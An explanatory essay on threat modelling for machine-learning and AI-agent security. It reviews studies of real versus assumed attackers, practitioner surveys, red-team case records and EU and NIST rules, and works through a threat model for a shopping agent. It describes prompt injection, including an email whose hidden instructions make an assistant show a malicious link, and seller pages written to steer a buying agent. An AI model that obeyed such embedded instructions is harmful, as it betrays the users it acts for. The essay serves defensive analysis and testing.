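A precise threat model can still describe an attacker that nobody has encountered. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared the attackers that researchers assume with those that companies face in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The team, which included employees of Meta and Norton, wrote up three case studies and reviewed 88 research papers.

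### Assumed attackers and real ones

Research on spam often assumes that a single classifier reads a post and blocks or allows it while the attacker watches the result. Facebook instead used four layers. The first looked for automated scripts, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth classified the content. Another stage then chose a response, such as banning the account, removing the post or waiting. A blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which layer was responsible. An attack that needs thousands of quick queries would probably set off the first layer before it revealed anything about the fourth.

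The second case study looked for adversarial examples in the records of a company that detects phishing websites from screenshots. In July 2022 its detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about half of them, stopping when they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool it. The tricks were simple. For example, 25 pages restyled a company's name, 23 blurred a logo and 20 used cropping. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that any of this involved computing gradients, but acknowledge that only the attackers could confirm it. The sample contains only pages with uncertain results, so it would miss any page that an expert had made the detector accept with high confidence.

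In the third, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, and the first team used the fewest. But that team had two specialists and finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates the time they spent working. Even so, a real phisher would probably prefer to send 288 more queries and finish a month sooner.

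The 88 papers came from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 per cent ran their tests on images, and only 5 per cent considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system, and 27 per cent never mentioned costs. The papers also labelled attackers inconsistently. Some gave a white-box attacker the training data and others did not, and one paper's "gray-box" attacker knew about as much as another's white-box attacker.

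Apruzzese and colleagues would drop terms such as "white-box" and "black-box". They want a threat model to state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, and whether the attacker can read or change it. They also want it to include estimates of the attacker's and defender's costs. They accept research that assumes an attacker who knows everything, but they object to using it to set a company's priorities.

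Some of the papers already considered parts of the system outside the model. In one, the attacker designs an image that turns into a different picture when the system shrinks it for the classifier. The attack succeeds even though the classifier labels the new picture correctly.

### What practitioners report

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI models or data what outsiders could see and change in their systems. They compared the answers with what six kinds of attack require: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, and two attacks that infer facts about the training data, such as whether it includes a particular person's record.

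All six were possible against at least some participants' systems, but often under tighter limits than researchers assume. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1 per cent of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6 per cent. The number of queries an outsider could send also differed from what published attacks need:

| Queries allowed | Participants | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
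|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1 per cent of participants did not answer. Adding up the rows shows that an attack that needs 100,000 queries would be possible against about 17 per cent of participants' systems, while one that needs a handful would be possible against up to 44 per cent. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend more research on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

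Poisoning research shows a similar mismatch with practice. Of 16 published attacks, 13 altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data and three altered more. Only 6.6 per cent of participants said that outsiders could access their training data. Many also collected data from public sources, which an attacker might be able to alter, but few took 10 to 30 per cent of their data from them. Some took more than that, so the published attacks could in principle work on them if the attacker controlled a large part of the public data they collected.

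These answers cannot show how often attacks happen or whether anyone wants to carry them out. Participants could report only the routes they knew about, so outsiders may have more access than the survey suggests. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and professional groups, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The answers date from 2023, and the survey left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about agents.

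In the study by Grosse and colleagues, participants who knew more about AI security did not report giving outsiders less access. The study suggests that the business model or the industry may determine access. For instance, a company that sells answers from its model has to let outsiders query it, however much its engineers know about the risks.

### When a hardened model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for models hardened against adversarial inputs. They make a break-even calculation like the one for image classifiers, with assumptions that favour hardening. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the hardened model makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. If the ordinary model's accuracy is A, hardening lowers it by z, and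 a share p of inputs are attacks, hardening reduces total errors only if

z < pA

If the unhardened model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the hardened model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. It may also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as the unhardened model.

This version treats all errors as equally costly. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a fraudster is less likely than an honest borrower to repay a loan approved by mistake. They still expect most companies to do better by changing the system around the model. A company could require a credit card to send queries, have people check a random sample of the model's outputs, or digitally sign its training data so that it can detect later changes.

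They tested this advice on eight documented attacks and found hardening most useful in two situations. In one, thieves have already taken the company's data, which makes a white-box attack possible. In the other, the company ships the model to customers, so an attacker can take a copy apart. The antivirus program Cylance is an example of the second. Its software contained a list for recognising trusted files, and the program accepted malware that had text from that list added to it, much as spam filters are fooled by the good-word attack.

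Their likelihood ratings for each kind of attack are judgements about an average company. They put the chance of training-data poisoning close to zero, but that rating doesn't cover attempts to influence an assistant's memory, which 31 companies had made by early 2026. They also excluded attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That exclusion makes sense in a study of whether to harden models against computed attacks, but a company deciding how to protect a chatbot would need to include attacks like the one on Tay.

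### Agents without a stated attacker

Research on agents has not settled on a standard attacker. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users decide what an agent may do. Six had no threat model.

Among the other 15, ten treated the agent itself as an adversary, because it might make things up or follow injected instructions. Six included makers of third-party tools as adversaries, two considered only other outside data, and one included the agent's provider. Twelve aimed to protect everything the agent does during a task, and three aimed only to stop it from leaking data.

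When a system promises to enforce the user's permissions, these choices affect which attacks the promise covers. A successful attack through a malicious calendar tool would break the promise of a system that distrusts tool makers, but it falls outside the promise of a system that trusts them. Six of the 21 systems (29 per cent) have no threat model, so their users can't tell which applies. That doesn't make those six less secure, and the 21 were selected from influential and recent work, so the percentage may not hold for the whole field.

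A usable threat model can be short, like the three-paragraph one in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The attacker can reach the agent only indirectly, through its message channels or through files, websites and add-ons that it uses. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the source code and default settings, that the language model may produce any output, and that the initial pairing, which establishes who the agent is communicating with, is secure. A reader can tell from this that the analysis covers a malicious file from a stranger but not someone who impersonates the user during pairing.

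The systems in these papers also differ from the products people use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 papers, 21 agents in production and 26 security plug-ins. It found that researchers pay little attention to the protections companies deploy, and that companies have not deployed the ones researchers favour. Most of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried relied on frequently asking the user for approval, but few of the 21 proposals did.

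### How Microsoft records a case

A *red team* attacks its own organisation's products to find weaknesses before others do. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's team does this. Its record of a case has five parts. Applied to an assistant that summarises email, they might read as follows:

- *System:* the assistant, including its access to the user's mailbox.
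- *Actor:* a scammer.
- *Technique:* an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant show the user a malicious link.
- *Weakness:* language models have trouble telling instructions from data.
- *Impact:* whatever happens when the user clicks, such as stolen data or malware on the computer.

The actor can be someone other than an attacker. In one case the team played a user in distress to see whether a chatbot's replies might make things worse. The weakness can also be unrelated to AI. A video-processing product contained an outdated component that an attacker could use to reach internal resources by uploading a specially made file.

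The team's first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people use it. The system's abilities determine which attacks are worth trying. A small model may be unable to read instructions in an encoding such as base64, so testing it with them would waste time. The likely harm depends on how the system is used, since the same model is much more dangerous summarising patients' records than helping someone write stories. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise starting from the possible impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. A team that starts from a favourite technique may find a weakness that nobody has a reason to exploit.

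The recorded impact isn't always the attacker's goal. In one case, text written over an image got a model to help with illegal activities. The record lists the impact as "generation of illegal content", which describes the output and not what the user wanted it for. Another record, about an automated telephone scam, lists financial loss and identity theft, which are much closer to a goal. The scheme also has no entry for the resources an attack requires or what the team left untested.

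Microsoft labels techniques with codes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Four of Microsoft's five published cases begin with the same code, for access to a model through its programming interface. The actors in those four are a malicious user, a scammer, a user in distress and an average user who asks for pictures of office workers. The code is accurate in every case but does not show what the actor wanted. The list of risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, also leaves the choice of goal to the reader. Such catalogues are most useful after an analyst has chosen a goal, for finding routes to it that the analyst has overlooked.

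### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires *high-risk* systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers must include measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned data, poisoned components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

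The article lists techniques and describes the attacker only broadly, so a developer can follow its wording without stating who would attack the system or why. Its phrase about third parties clearly covers a stranger who tampers with a bank's credit-scoring model, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers an employee with permission to change the training data, or the bank itself.

Grosse and colleagues regard "where appropriate" as crucial, because companies give outsiders such different access that not every attack is possible against every system. The phrase makes the rule workable, but somebody still has to decide what is appropriate, which is hard without naming an attacker. A threat model could justify that decision, though the article doesn't ask for one. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in both this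 article and Article 55, which covers general-purpose models, and hope to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more direct about attackers. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign its safety and security chapter. Those who do agree to set a *security goal*, which specifies the kinds of attacker their protections should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. Like RAND's security levels, the goal specifies who the attackers are more clearly than what they want.

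NIST takes the use case as its starting point. Its *overlays* adapt a large existing catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five: using a generative assistant, using a predictive model, using one agent, using several agents, and developing AI. (The title said "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order on what US agencies should call the technology.)

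The most detailed draft so far, an outline for predictive models (NIST, 2026), describes two uses, screening job applicants and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. NIST plans to match attacks from its taxonomy to controls, and the listed controls include threat modelling by the developer. The use case therefore determines much of the system boundary, but whoever does the threat modelling chooses the attackers. In the recruitment example, an applicant might want an interview, while a competitor might want the company to turn away good candidates. The competitor could try to corrupt the results of interviews and hires, which the company uses to update the model. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

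Of these three texts, only the code of practice directly requires developers to name attackers. The overlays would prompt developers to do so through one control among many, and Article 15 does not specify whether they must.

### A threat model for a shopping agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that searches online shops, reads product pages, remembers customers' preferences and pays with a stored card. The agent's threat model could fit on one page. The figures in this example are invented.

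| Entry | Shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The model, the software that runs its tools, its memory, the stored card, and the screen where customers approve orders. The shops' own computers are outside. |
| Assets | Customers' money and purchase history, their interest in getting a suitable product, and other people's chance to buy scarce goods |
| Attackers and goals | A seller wants customers to buy its overpriced headphones. A fraudster wants payment for goods that don't exist. A ticket tout, who is a customer, wants to buy up concert seats and resell them. |
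| Access | The seller and the fraudster control their own web pages and can practise on an ordinary account. The tout can send any request from many accounts. None of them has the weights. |
| Cost to the attacker | $500 to write and test a misleading product page, $2,000 to set up a convincing fake shop, $10 for each extra account |
| Exclusions | Thieves who have a customer's unlocked phone, dishonest employees of the company, and payments from shops to the company for better placement |
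| Test of success | *Seller:* a customer buys the headphones who would have bought something else without the misleading text. *Fraudster:* a payment goes through and the customer can't recover it. *Tout:* one person gets more than four seats for the same concert. |
| Review | 1 April 2027, or earlier if the agent gets a new tool or a new model |

Customers might object to the last exclusion, but because the company has written it down, they know that a security claim based on this page doesn't cover paid placement.

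The cost entry helps to set a pass mark for the test. Suppose that 20,000 customers a month ask the agent for headphones, and that the seller makes an extra $15 on each sale the misleading page wins. If the page changes a share r of those purchases, it pays for itself within a month when

20,000 × r × $15 > $500

which means that r is above about 0.17 per cent. The company could hire testers to write the best misleading pages they can, then run each shopping task with and without the misleading text. If none of 1,800 independent trials changed the purchase, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that pages like these succeed less than 0.17 per cent of the time. A seller who found a better wording might still do well. A page that went unnoticed for a year would also have twelve times as long to earn back the $500, so the company would need to get the rate below 0.014 per cent or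 find and block such pages within weeks.
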